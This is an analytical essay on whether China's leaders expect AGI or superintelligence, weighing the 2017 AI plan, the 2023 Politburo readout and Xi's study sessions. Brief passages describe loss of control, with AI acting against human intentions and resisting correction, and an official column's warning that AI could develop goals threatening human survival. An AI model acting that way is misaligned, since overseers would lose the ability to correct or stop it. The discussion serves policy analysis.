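# Do China's top leaders expect AGI or superintelligence? The evidence and its limits

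## What would it mean for China's leaders to expect AGI, and where would it show?

China's leaders have treated artificial intelligence as a national priority for most of a decade. In 2017 the State Council, the country's cabinet, set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Outside observers agree on this but disagree about what Xi Jinping, head of the Communist Party and the state, and the few people around him expect AI to become.

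China's leaders may expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. They may also expect superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Or they may see AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, which changes many industries without being a mind or an agent. A government that holds this last view will care most about diffusion, the spread of existing AI through factories, services and public offices, and does not need an opinion on when machines will overtake people. Official vocabulary does not show which view the leaders hold, because the Chinese phrase usually translated as "AGI", *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), can also mean general-purpose AI.

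### The dispute

Many people in Washington assume that Beijing is racing to AGI, and this assumption has affected policy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the Biden administration's restrictions on chip sales partly to a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, told Thompson (2026) in *How China Thinks About AI* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent believes a China with superintelligence could demolish American cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep the United States in permanent subservience.

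Many China specialists reject the premise that China is racing to build AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) that the leadership has not made AGI a national target and that any race is among American companies.

In 2025 the newsletter ChinaTalk published an anonymous essay that presented the two readings as a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic". The Believer starts with official statements, above all a spring 2023 meeting at which the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, stressed developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The Skeptic replies that the bureaucracy interpreted this modestly. When the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology invited projects under that heading, it described data centres with just 1,024 graphics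 processors and listed the subject beside the metaverse and humanoid robots.

The Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with its R1 model in January 2025, and within weeks its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi. The Believer takes these meetings as serious state recognition. The Skeptic points out that hardware firms such as Huawei and BYD got the best seats at the meeting with Xi, and that the government's annual work report then promised AI-enabled phones and computers. The Believer also cites a Bank of China programme worth 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years. The Skeptic notes that this is about $28 billion a year, which also has to cover robots, new materials and biomanufacturing.

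The exchange over chips comes closest to a real test. The Believer argues that without American export controls, China would already have clusters of 100,000 processors. The Skeptic answers that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, by one estimate, but scattered them over small sites, many of them underused. In the Skeptic's view, someone convinced that AGI was close would have concentrated the chips.

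ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had won the debate, most firmly on government policy, where it found no clear evidence that senior officials expected AGI soon. It said its verdict would change if the state or large investors radically centralised resources while altering their public tone. That autumn, Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* gave the fullest statement of the Believer's side, treating diffusion and frontier research as two pillars of one strategy. If that is right, a government programme to put AI into factories is not evidence against an interest in AGI. In 2026 Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab wrote, in ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, that the purely economic reading had become harder to defend because the new Five-Year Plan mentions AGI separately from general-purpose large models.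 Others remain sceptical. Kyle Chan, testifying to a House committee in April 2026, acknowledged that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk of AGI but described Chinese policymakers as running several different AI races.

### Four beliefs

The disagreement is partly about what would count as expecting AGI. ChinaTalk calls people "AGI-pilled" if they believe that AI surpassing humans across essentially all cognitive fields is possible and likely to arrive within years rather than decades, a belief that then justifies large-scale investment. A leader could accept some of this and reject the rest, so it helps to consider each belief separately.

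The least demanding belief is that AI is economically decisive. Subsidies for industrial AI, plans for diffusion and speeches about productivity are all evidence of this belief, and hardly anyone doubts that Xi holds it. Sheehan told Thompson that Xi sees AI as an enabler of a huge number of industries. Because this belief is enough to explain such policies and speeches, they are weak evidence that China's leaders expect AGI or superintelligence. The Skeptic points out that China's $47 billion state chip fund makes sense on ordinary economic or military grounds.

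A leader may also believe that human-level general AI is possible without having a date in mind. Signs of this belief would include treating AGI as a research goal in its own right, apart from chatbots and large models, and patiently funding institutes that study it. China has some of this. Since 2020 the Beijing city government and the science ministry have backed the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the Jamestown Foundation presents as a flagship of the state's pursuit of AGI. But a government can fund one speculative project among many without committing itself to much, and the scientists may not mean the same thing by AGI as Washington does. In an interview reproduced in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, the institute's dean, Song-Chun Zhu, said that most people who talk about AGI in companies use the term for fundraising. His own candidate for AGI is Tong Tong,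 a simulated child who began with toys on a tabletop and has since progressed to household chores and a virtual town.

Leaders who expected AGI within five or ten years, rather than merely thinking it possible, would have reason to set dates for it, concentrate scarce chips in a few laboratories, and rethink schools and pensions for an economy in which machines do most mental work. According to The Wire China, most of the influential policy advisers regard current methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably an inadequate one, so they think AGI is possible but doubt that it is near. The absence of a crash programme is weaker evidence against a belief in near-term AGI than it seems, because a country short of the best chips cannot build the largest clusters whatever its leaders think. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute also told Thompson that Chinese labs see themselves as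 fast followers who can rely on American labs' work on the hard problems. A leader who shared that outlook might expect AGI soon and still see no reason to fund an attempt to build it first.

The most far-reaching belief is that superintelligence would follow. It usually rests on the idea of an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in capability once AI systems take over improving AI. Signs that leaders hold this belief would include speaking of machines that improve themselves, treating the first arrival of superintelligence as a lasting shift in military power, or stopping firms from giving away their strongest models. Another sign would be talk of loss of control (失控), in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. People can hold the other beliefs without this one. For example, the blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, has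 the impression that Chinese AI companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence.

A warning about AI catastrophe shows that its author thinks the danger is possible, but the author doesn't necessarily expect it, since even a small chance of disaster can justify precautions. ChinaTalk's Believer is therefore only partly right to argue that nobody who doubts transformative AI has reason to worry about existential risk from it. Someone who thinks transformative AI is unlikely can still have reason to worry.

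Expecting AGI also differs from wanting it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think it unclear whether China's top leaders see AGI as a desirable goal, and a ruling party that prizes control could expect such a technology and dread it. ChinaTalk's debate was about intent, specifically whether China is racing, so its verdict only partly applies to what the leaders expect.

All this suggests a simple test for each piece of evidence: how much likelier is it if the leaders hold the belief than if they do not? In the notation of probability, the quantity that matters is the ratio

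$$\frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{leaders hold the belief})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{leaders do not hold it})}$$

A plan to put AI into hospitals and steelworks is little evidence of whether China's leaders think AGI is near, because a government would want it either way. An order moving most of the country's AI chips to one laboratory would be much stronger evidence that they do. Silence is harder to interpret, since leaders may have reasons to keep quiet whatever they believe.

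### Whose expectation

In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian recommends first asking, "What do you mean by AGI, and who do you mean by China?" Qian found two articles about AGI as a concept in "Way to AGI", a Chinese hobbyists' wiki with more than two million visitors. Much of the rest was advice on making money from chatbots.

The top leadership is a much smaller group, centred on the Politburo Standing Committee, which had seven members when the Party last chose one in 2022. Xi leads it, and its members include Li Qiang, the premier, and Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier in charge of the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission. The wider Politburo began with 24 members in 2022 and has since lost some to purges. One of them, General Zhang Youxia, was purged in January 2026, in what China Leadership Monitor describes as the peak of a purge of the military leadership. The Politburo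 acts in the name of the Central Committee, which has about two hundred full members and meets roughly once a year.

The State Council, led by the premier, turns the Party's decisions into government policy. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, a 2018 restructuring under Xi moved a significant share of the council's authority to the Party. Ministries and local governments rank below the council. Firms and scientists are outside this hierarchy but remain subject to its authority.

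People at each of these levels have their own reasons to talk about AGI. A ministry may want a budget, a province may want data centres, and a founder wants to impress investors. Ideas do reach leaders from below. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that not all policy comes from Xi and that intellectuals help to frame it. But whether a particular view has reached the top has to be shown case by case. Jamestown's essay skips this step. It cites the Alibaba chief executive's remark that AGI is a certainty, which is good evidence about Alibaba, as a sign that the Party-state now considers general intelligence attainable.

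### How an official text comes to be

Almost everything outsiders know about the leaders' views comes from texts that the Party chose to publish. Wang (2025), in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, a study for the research organisation RAND, describes how the important ones are written. The Party picks a team, which researches and writes a draft under instructions from political leaders. Leaders and others with a stake in the text then comment on it, often at length. Finally, the relevant body, typically the Politburo, approves it. The report to a Party Congress, which meets every five years, takes about a year and draws several thousand suggested revisions.

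Much of the work on these documents goes into fixed phrases, which the Party calls *tifa* (提法) and officials treat as exact. In 2013 the leadership changed the role of markets in allocating resources from "fundamental" to "decisive", and Party outlets explained at some length why the new adjective was more accurate. So a change from one term for AI to another in such a document is probably deliberate. The Center for Strategic Translation's *How to Read a Party Congress Report* shows the standard way to investigate a change like this, which is to trace the phrase back through earlier plans, speeches and meeting summaries and note when the wording changed.

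The drafting process also limits what the finished text can reveal. Leaders argue in internal (内部) channels and release the result through public (公开) ones. Miller's *Valedictory* (2018), an essay on decades of reading Chinese media, calls the internal channel the input side of decision-making and the public one the output side. If Politburo members disagree about whether AGI is five years away or fifty, outsiders can't read the papers in which they say so. Outsiders see the policy the members could agree on. Miller defends studying published texts on the grounds that they are at least authentic. They may be untrue, but somebody in authority decided to print them.

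Public accounts of Politburo study sessions are filtered in the same way. At these sessions, the Politburo hears a lecture by an outside expert, and Xi speaks. CSIS treats the choice of topic as a signal of what the senior leadership considers important. But the public usually gets only a readout, an official summary that condenses Xi's remarks and omits the lecture.

Texts also differ in weight. The order below follows Wang for Party documents and newspapers, but placing government documents among them is partly a matter of judgement.

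| Kind of text | Who stands behind it | What it is good evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Party Congress reports, Central Committee decisions and communiqués, five-year plans | The leadership as a body | Agreed policy |
| Xi's speeches and articles, in full or in readouts | Xi, through editors | Xi's priorities, and the line others must follow |
| State Council plans, the premier's work reports | The cabinet, under Party direction | What the leaders want the government to do |
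| *People's Daily* editorials, then its "commentator" articles | The Central Committee, which approves the views in them | The authorised explanation of a policy |
| Ministry and local documents | The officials who carry policy out | How the bureaucracy understands its orders |
| Signed articles by senior officials | One person with standing | One view among several at or near the top |
| Signed expert articles, website columns | The author and an editor | What people may say in public |

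Xi's own words deserve more attention than their place in the table suggests, because the Party now checks its regulations and policy documents against his speeches, Wang reports, and because what the leadership believes is partly a question of what Xi believes. Below the table's top rows, repeating a phrase is weak evidence of belief. Officials show loyalty by repeating the leaders' phrases word for word, a practice called *biaotai* (表态), so a province that writes *tongyong rengong zhineng* into its plan after the Politburo has used the phrase may be showing little more than obedience. Wang also warns against counting words. Many analysts emphasised that "security" appeared 91 times in the 2022 Congress report, up from 54 in the previous one, although a Party newspaper had criticised that way of reading documents ten years earlier.

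Even a high-ranking text may not show which of the beliefs a leader holds. At a study session in April 2025, Xi urged the Politburo to seize the initiative and win the advantage in AI. Jamestown Foundation reads this as a tacit endorsement of the view that AGI is attainable, but a leader who saw AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity would have said the same.

Sources below the top leadership can be far more explicit, but they carry much less authority. In June 2026 the Party magazine *Red Flag Manuscripts* printed essays by three scholars under the title "The stronger AI gets, what do we need more?" (红旗文稿, *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, 2026), which the editors offered for readers' reference. One of them, Yang Jianlei, called AI a general-purpose technology and a new kind of production tool, and denied that people really want to develop a separate "mind". Five months later, 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战*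 (2026) ("What practical challenges face the global governance of AI"), a column on the website of the Party's leading theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. The column directs readers to a longer essay under the byline Qing Yuan. Sheehan, whom jacquesthibs cites, considers *Qiushi*'s warning the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers may still take it as the journal's own opinion, which would be much harder to do if the same sentence appeared in a Politburo readout or a Central Committee document.

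## Did the 2017 plan and the 2023 Politburo meeting make general AI a goal?

People who believe that Beijing has long pursued AGI usually cite two official texts, the State Council's AI plan of July 2017 and the readout of a Politburo meeting in April 2023. Each uses the ambiguous phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* once. The plan lists it as one research topic among dozens, while in the readout the top leadership gives a brief instruction about it without defining the phrase.

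### What the 2017 plan asked for

The State Council published its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* on 20 July 2017. The plan divides the years to 2030 into three stages. Each stage has a target for the core AI industry, another for the related industries that AI stimulates, and a set of research aims.

| By | China's standing in AI | Core industry | Related industries | Research aims |
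|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the world's most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | Important progress in big-data, cross-media, swarm, hybrid and autonomous intelligence |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and uses | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | Breakthroughs in AI that can learn autonomously |
| 2030 | World-leading overall, and a main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | Major breakthroughs in brain-inspired, autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence |

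The 2017 plan does not make general AI a goal for any of its three dates, or set a date by which machines should match people. *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (Sheehan, 2018) gives the industry target as $150 billion. AI that could do most intellectual work would be worth far more, which suggests that whoever set the target did not expect such AI, though they may simply have projected the existing industry forward.

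After its goals, the 2017 plan lists eight areas of basic theory: big-data intelligence, cross-media perception, hybrid intelligence (people and machines thinking together), swarm intelligence (many people or machines working together), autonomous control and decision-making, advanced machine learning, brain-inspired computing, and quantum computing for AI. It also lists eight key technologies, which are closer to products: knowledge engines, cross-media analysis, swarm systems, hybrid systems, unmanned vehicles and robots, virtual reality, AI chips, and language processing.

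The phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* appears in a box of research topics that supplements the main text. It is in the last of five topics under big-data intelligence, "data-driven mathematical models and theories of general AI" (数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论). The main text on big-data intelligence calls for progress in unsupervised learning and deep reasoning but does not use the phrase. The description of the flagship national research project that the plan set up does not use it either.

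"Strong AI" (强人工智能), a common Chinese term for machines with humanlike minds, does not appear in the plan. The plan's list of computing platforms includes a 大规模超级智能计算支撑环境, which means a very large environment for intelligent computing, though a hurried reader might mistake it for a reference to superintelligence.

Brain-inspired intelligence (类脑智能) is far more prominent in the plan than general AI. The Chinese word for "brain-inspired" occurs about twenty times, counting references to chips and sensors, and the idea is among the goals for 2030. The plan calls for researchers to model how the brain encodes information, remembers, learns and reasons, and to build hardware capable of common-sense reasoning and of growing in intelligence. These passages are better evidence of an ambition like AGI than the plan's one mention of general AI. But the plan lists brain-inspired computing among the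 lines of research that might change how AI works, and it doesn't call for a machine with the full range of human abilities.

In most of the plan, "autonomous intelligence" (自主智能) refers to drones, driverless cars, ships, trains and robots, which is less ambitious than the term suggests. The autonomous learning in the 2025 goal is a broader idea, but the drafters do not define it, and they treat it as a problem in machine-learning theory, alongside adaptive learning.

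The plan's boldest wording is about hybrid intelligence. It calls for systems whose learning and thinking "approach or exceed the level of human intelligence" (接近或超过人类智能水平). The research topics under that heading begin with methods that keep a "person in the loop" (人在回路), so the phrase does not necessarily describe AGI, though it could be read that way out of context. For example, a doctor working with a diagnostic program can outperform a doctor alone without the program being an AGI. The plan's call for "superhuman perception" is narrower still, since it is about machines that see and hear better than people.

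The plan's description of future work is better evidence of what its drafters expected than any of these terms. AI would take over more and more simple, repetitive and dangerous tasks, people would have more scope for creativity, and there would be more good jobs. Collaboration between people and machines would become the main way of producing goods and services, and the state would retrain workers whose simple, repetitive jobs disappeared. Some of this may be reassurance, since governments like to promise good jobs. But the description fits a view of AI as a general-purpose technology, and it would be odd if the drafters expected machines to do most intellectual work by 2030.

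Under the plan, regulators dealing with AI's dangers should focus on employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term. The plan also calls for international research on "robot alienation" (机器人异化). Wei Dai, who retranslated the safety section in a comment on a LessWrong post by fortyeridania (2017), *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI*, guessed that the phrase meant robots developing alien values. Another commenter passed on the suggestion that it meant the alienation of people who lose their jobs to robots. If Wei Dai guessed correctly, someone involved in drafting the plan was thinking about loss of control in 2017, but an unexplained two-word phrase is not enough evidence to establish that.

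### AGI or general-purpose AI?

The best-known argument that the Chinese phrase does mean AGI comes from William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. In an interview with Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat, they said that Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher who spent years in China, popularised the English term in the early 2000s, and that his colleague Pei Wang proposed *tongyong rengong zhineng* for the same concept. They also said that their team had studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and found the two terms used interchangeably, often with "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese. They concluded that both countries were "talking the same endgame".

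Earlier work by Hannas, Chang and colleagues, *China's Advanced AI Research* (2022), supports a weaker claim. They rejected "AGI" as a label for *tongyong rengong zhineng* because English speakers associate it with human-level intelligence. After examining hundreds of Chinese documents, they took the Chinese phrase to mean a search for more broadly capable AI, which might turn out to be less capable than people, about as capable, or more capable. They praised the Chinese word order, which puts "general" before "artificial intelligence", because it avoids suggesting that machines must copy human intelligence. On this reading, a Chinese official can endorse *tongyong rengong zhineng* without expecting machines to match people.

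In *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) define general AI as AI that replicates or exceeds most human cognitive skills, and call it China's "state-sponsored goal". They cite their 2022 report for that claim, but that report defined the term more loosely. They acknowledge in an endnote that the Chinese phrase sometimes means "general-purpose AI". CSET has good evidence that Chinese scientists want broadly capable AI and that the state funds some of them, but much weaker evidence that the state has set human-level AI as a goal.

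The 2022 report's reading of the plan's call for a "first-mover advantage" (先发优势) has a similar problem. Hannas and colleagues think the phrase implies an ever-widening lead, because future AI could produce better versions of itself. Anyone who believed this would be expecting something close to an intelligence explosion. But the plan doesn't mention AI improving itself either time it uses the phrase, and a government could also want a first-mover advantage in a technology that doesn't improve itself, such as electric cars.

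The opposing case appears in an essay whose title denies that the 2017 plan made building AGI a goal. In a LessWrong discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, one commenter called the essay's argument compelling and reported its conclusion that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" is usually the better translation of the Chinese phrase. The commenter added that even the English term "artificial general intelligence" can simply mean AI that works in several domains, but conceded that the Chinese phrase is ambiguous and depends heavily on context.

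The plan's wording elsewhere gives the essay some support. The word *tongyong* (通用) occurs five other times, for chips, software, a computing architecture, computing models and technical standards, and each time it means "general-purpose" or "common". Written Chinese also has no spaces between words, so the disputed topic could mean "general mathematical models and theories of AI", with "general" describing the models. But a word can lose its everyday meaning inside a technical term, and a specialist in 2017 could well have known the phrase as the translation of AGI. Nothing in the plan settles which meaning the drafters intended. Even if they did mean AGI, they asked only for mathematical models and theories of it, as the last topic on a short list.

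The Jamestown Foundation also cites a second passage in the plan, which calls for AI with "strong generalization capabilities" (强泛化能力). It takes this as proof that the State Council had made generalisable intelligence a core research target. But in machine learning, generalisation means performing well on examples that were not in the training data. A program that accurately reads X-rays from hospitals outside its training data generalises well, even if it can do nothing else. Jamestown's essay also weakens its own case by stating that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term *tongyong rengong zhineng*, shortly after quoting that term from the 2017 plan.

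Jamestown also suggests that the plan made the ambition for general intelligence part of the term "new-generation AI", and that Xi takes up this ambition when he uses the term. Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017) reports how Wang Zhigang, then vice-minister of science and technology, explained the term when the plan came out. He listed deep learning, the integration of several disciplines and human-machine collaboration among its features. The plan's opening paragraph has a similar list, which adds swarm intelligence and autonomous control but not generality.

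### The Politburo's sentence of April 2023

On 28 April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Xi chaired a Politburo meeting on the economy. Xinhua's *Xi presides over meeting on economic work* (2023) is the official English readout. Most of it deals with weak demand, housing, local government debt and jobs for graduates. In the paragraph on industry, the Politburo tells officials to build more charging points and energy storage for electric vehicles and to renovate the power grid. It ends the paragraph by saying that importance "must be attached to the development of artificial general intelligence", and in the same sentence calls for a good environment for innovation and high alert against risks.

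In *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI that June, Heide noted that no previous Politburo readout had promoted general AI, and that the 2017 plan and later documents had rarely mentioned general systems. The leadership had turned a phrase from a list of research topics into an instruction, which makes the 2023 sentence much stronger evidence than anything in the plan.

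It is less clear what the leaders meant by the phrase. Xinhua translated it as "artificial general intelligence", but that is also the standard dictionary equivalent. Readers at the time disagreed about its meaning. In a note to investors dated the day of the meeting, the broker Zheshang Securities said it meant "AGI", which it explained as machines that think like people and can do many kinds of work. The note then recommended seven areas to watch, including smart cars, home appliances and care for the elderly. South China Morning Post's *China’s leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* described AGI as a more powerful version of current AI. The state-run *Economic Daily*, which Heide cites, defined the phrase as an AI system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", a demanding definition that does not require human-level ability.

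ChatGPT explains the timing whichever way the term is translated. In 2017 the State Council had named speech and image recognition as China's strongest AI technologies, and each does one kind of job. ChatGPT could write, translate and program. Officials needed a name for AI with that range, and *tongyong rengong zhineng* was available. The Politburo would probably have issued the sentence whether it regarded chatbots as a useful new industry or believed human-level AI was coming, so the sentence is very weak evidence for either belief over the other.

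The warning about risk does not help much either. It could reflect worry about machines escaping human control or about chatbots saying the wrong thing about the Party. A few weeks later, the Beijing city government wrote its own measures, which required security assessments for models with "social mobilisation capabilities", meaning the ability to sway public opinion on a large scale. The city government also wanted research on aligning AI with human intentions, which Heide notes is a central part of safety work at leading AI companies. City officials had both kinds of risk in mind, and the Politburo's wording could cover both.

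The verb is also mild. The leaders told officials to "attach importance to" (重视) general AI, whereas in the same paragraph they told them to consolidate and expand China's lead in electric vehicles and named the equipment to build. They gave no target, budget or responsible ministry for general AI. Readouts of economic meetings don't usually include such details, so their absence shows only that the sentence did not launch a programme by itself.

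### How officials used the phrase afterwards

The city of Beijing responded first, in May 2023, with measures to promote general AI. Its immediate problem was a shortage of computing power, so it planned to subsidise cloud computing for developers and borrow capacity from neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei. The measures use "general AI" in two senses without distinguishing them. One passage, which Hannas and colleagues quote, calls for "large models and other general artificial intelligence technology systems" (大模型等通用人工智能技术体系). Large models already existed, so the term here includes existing technology. A later item calls for "exploring new paths" to general AI through robots and brain-inspired systems, which makes sense only if general AI did not yet exist.

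Elsewhere the phrase mostly became a label for products companies could already sell. The Jamestown Foundation cites Anhui province's three-year action plan for general AI as a step towards AGI, along with a national contest there with more than 300 teams and a similar contest in Inner Mongolia for over 120 companies. But both contests were "application" competitions, and AGI did not exist to be applied, so the organisers must have meant large models or something close to them.

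Scientists and local governments used the phrase "general AI" more ambitiously. In March 2024 Wu Zhaohui, vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a former vice-minister of science, said that China must explore several routes to general AI, including robots and combining human and machine intelligence. That April, Beijing's Haidian district issued a research plan for embodied AI, meaning systems that learn by interacting with their surroundings. A year later Shanghai published a programme that divided general AI into fields such as embodied, spatial and brain-inspired intelligence. These are better signs of interest in AI beyond today's chatbots, but they come from well below the Politburo.

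The Politburo did not adopt "general AI" as its standard name for AI. In Xinhua's readout of its April 2025 meeting on the economy, the line on AI called for speeding up the AI+ initiative, the government's programme for spreading AI through the economy. The readout of a study session on AI that same day stressed applications in its title and referred to "new-generation AI" in its opening. That July, Sinolytics' *Chasing artificial general intelligence* (2025) concluded that China had not made AGI an official national goal, although talk of it had grown in policy circles and business. The phrase returned in a document of the highest rank in March 2026, when the 15th Five-Year Plan called for exploring paths to general AI.

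### Whose beliefs the 2017 plan records

Experts from across the bureaucracy drafted the 2017 plan, according to *AI Policy and China* by DigiChina, a Stanford-based group that translated the plan. The four translators disagreed about its significance. One interpretation was that it was traditional central planning and "not a moonshot", and another was that it was a bureaucratic manoeuvre by its drafters. Both fit the text. The plan lists eight theories, each with its own topics, which look like the combined requests of many research communities, and it promises support for original work on which scientists do not agree. The line on general AI shows that some contributor wanted it there and that nobody with enough power took it out, but not that Xi or any other leader ever considered the idea.

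The way the plan was carried out weakened the connection further. Sheehan argued in 2018 that how 31 provinces and hundreds of cities implemented the plan mattered more than Beijing's pronouncements. The public record is also mostly civilian. *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI* reports that Ó hÉigeartaigh, who rejects the idea that Beijing is racing to AGI, acknowledged that he could not see into the defence sector. The 2017 plan called for AI to support military command, war-gaming and equipment, but these specific uses need not involve general intelligence.

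The leaders approved the plan's main goals, which were world leadership in AI, large industries and better public services, so these goals are fair evidence of what they wanted in 2017. It is harder to tell what they expected AI to become. The plan required officials to keep forecasting how AI would develop, and it set up a committee of experts to advise on major decisions. Those forecasts would be better evidence of the leaders' expectations than the plan, but such advice normally stays in the Party's internal channels.

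## What did Xi Jinping and other leaders say about AI's future before 2026?

The fullest public record of Xi's views on AI before 2026 comes from two Politburo study sessions, held on 31 October 2018 and 25 April 2025. At both he described AI as a technology that would help decide which countries lead in science and industry. Neither readout records him predicting that machines would match or surpass people, or forecasting what AI would be able to do by any date.

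Xi had spoken more loosely in June 2014, when he told members of China's national academies of science and engineering that some AI robots already had a considerable degree of "autonomous thinking and learning ability" (自主思维和学习能力), a remark that China News Service recalled in 2026. He added that there were many other new technologies like this. No robot in 2014 could think in the way that AGI would require, so a Chinese leader can talk about thinking machines without having AGI in mind.

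The study sessions are better evidence because they are so carefully prepared. According to ChinaTalk, Party officials choose the expert and work on the lecture with him, sometimes through three rehearsals. One professor took more than three months to prepare. The sessions usually settle and broadcast a view the leader already holds, and rarely introduce new policy. The readouts are therefore a good guide to what Xi wanted the Politburo and lower officials to think about AI.

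### The 2018 session

Official English coverage of the 2018 session was thin, but DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018) translates the longer Chinese readout. Xi explained AI's importance in four phrases containing the word "strategic", and Xinhua was still quoting them in July 2026. He said that whether China could seize the new industrial revolution was a strategic question, and that AI was the "strategic technology" (战略性技术) leading that revolution. He also called AI a "strategic handhold" (战略抓手) in the global contest over science and a "strategic resource" (战略资源) for raising productivity.

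Xi compared AI to the lead goose (头雁) of a flock, meaning that progress in AI drives progress in other industries. Huanqiu, a state-run news site, later illustrated this with a steel-rolling mill in Liaoning province, where digital controls had raised labour productivity by 65 per cent.

Most of the 2018 speech was about how to use AI. Xi wanted it in schools, hospitals, housing, transport, domestic service and the care of elderly and disabled people. He also wanted it in policing, environmental protection and government decision-making. He told officials to support basic research, train more specialists, keep core technologies under Chinese control and study AI themselves.

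Xi devoted only a few lines to AI's dangers. He said officials should analyse and prevent "potential risks", protect the public and national security, and keep AI "secure, reliable, and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). They should also study legal and ethical problems and establish the necessary laws. He did not name a particular danger, but he had been a little more specific the month before, when he listed employment among the areas in which AI raised new questions in a letter to the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

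### Did the 2018 speech presuppose AGI?

The Jamestown Foundation sees a larger ambition in the 2018 speech. Its essay argues that Xi was putting the 2017 plan's AGI objectives into practice, and describes the speech as a blueprint that "presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used". As evidence, it cites his appeal to scientists to enter the "no man's land" (无人区) at the frontier of AI, his call for "transformative and disruptive breakthroughs" (变革性、颠覆性突破), and his emphasis on combining disciplines, leading in theory and controlling key technologies.

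Xi did draw on the 2017 plan. He named the same scientific and technical causes of AI's progress, from the mobile internet to brain science, then repeated the list of AI's features from the plan's opening paragraph in the same order. That list does not include generality. In the readout, he also does not mention the parts of the plan that come closest to stating an AGI objective, which are its research topic on general AI and its phrase about systems that approach or exceed human intelligence.

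Xi has also used similarly bold language about research in other technologies. In October 2019 he chaired a study session on blockchain, the record-keeping technology behind cryptocurrencies, and asked for stronger basic research so that China would stand "at the very forefront of theory" (走在理论最前沿) in that field. He asks for original research and Chinese control in many technologies, and would have asked for them in AI whatever he thought of AGI.

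Xi's request for basic research was plainer at the April 2025 session than in 2018. He asked for "breakthroughs" in "basic theory, methods, and tools" (基础理论、方法、工具), and left out "disruptive", "transformative" and the no man's land. This is another problem for Jamestown's account, which presents the session as the culmination of seven years of growing ambition for AGI. The words he left out were probably never about AGI. If they did show an interest in it, that interest had faded by the time Chinese companies were building some of the world's best models.

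A weaker version of Jamestown's claim is easier to support. Xi's instruction to support scientists at the frontier was open-ended, and a laboratory that wanted to work on general intelligence could cite it when asking for money. The 2018 lecturer, Gao Wen, co-wrote a paper in 2021 on the security risks of AGI, so he may have raised the subject with the Politburo, though his lecture remains unpublished. Xi's speech allowed for research on AGI, but nothing in it depends on AGI being possible.

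### What changed in April 2025

By the 2025 session, ChatGPT had been out for nearly two and a half years, American export controls had cut China off from the best AI chips, and DeepSeek had shown that a Chinese company could come close to the leading American models. Xi's definition of AI had barely changed. He still called it the strategic technology leading a new industrial revolution, and added that it was "profoundly changing" how people work and live (深刻改变人类生产生活方式). The readout no longer included the long list of public services from 2018.

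The order to "concentrate our efforts" (集中力量) on high-end chips and basic software was new. CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, which shows the Chinese readout beside an English translation, includes Xi's admission that China still had "shortcomings and weaknesses" (短板弱项) in basic theory and core technologies. That sentence is missing from CSET's translation, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

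Xi wanted China's AI hardware and software to be "autonomous and controllable" (自主可控). In DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*, a collection of comments by specialists, the editor explains that the phrase means free of troublesome dependence on foreigners, though an English reader could take it for a worry about AI escaping human control. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society read the passage as a direct response to American chip controls. He thought China's leaders also had a growing sense that the United States meant to race to AGI and use it to gain a decisive advantage. If he was right, they took American intentions seriously, but they could have done so while doubting that AGI was near. China had just lost access to the best chips and would have wanted its own whatever its leaders believed about AGI.

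Xi also asked for AI to "lead the transformation of scientific research paradigms" (以人工智能引领科研范式变革) and speed up discovery in every field. This comes closer than anything else new in 2025 to a claim about very capable AI, because "every field" includes AI research itself, where an intelligence explosion would begin. But Xi did not make that connection, and much narrower systems were already changing science. Six months earlier, the makers of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, had shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry.

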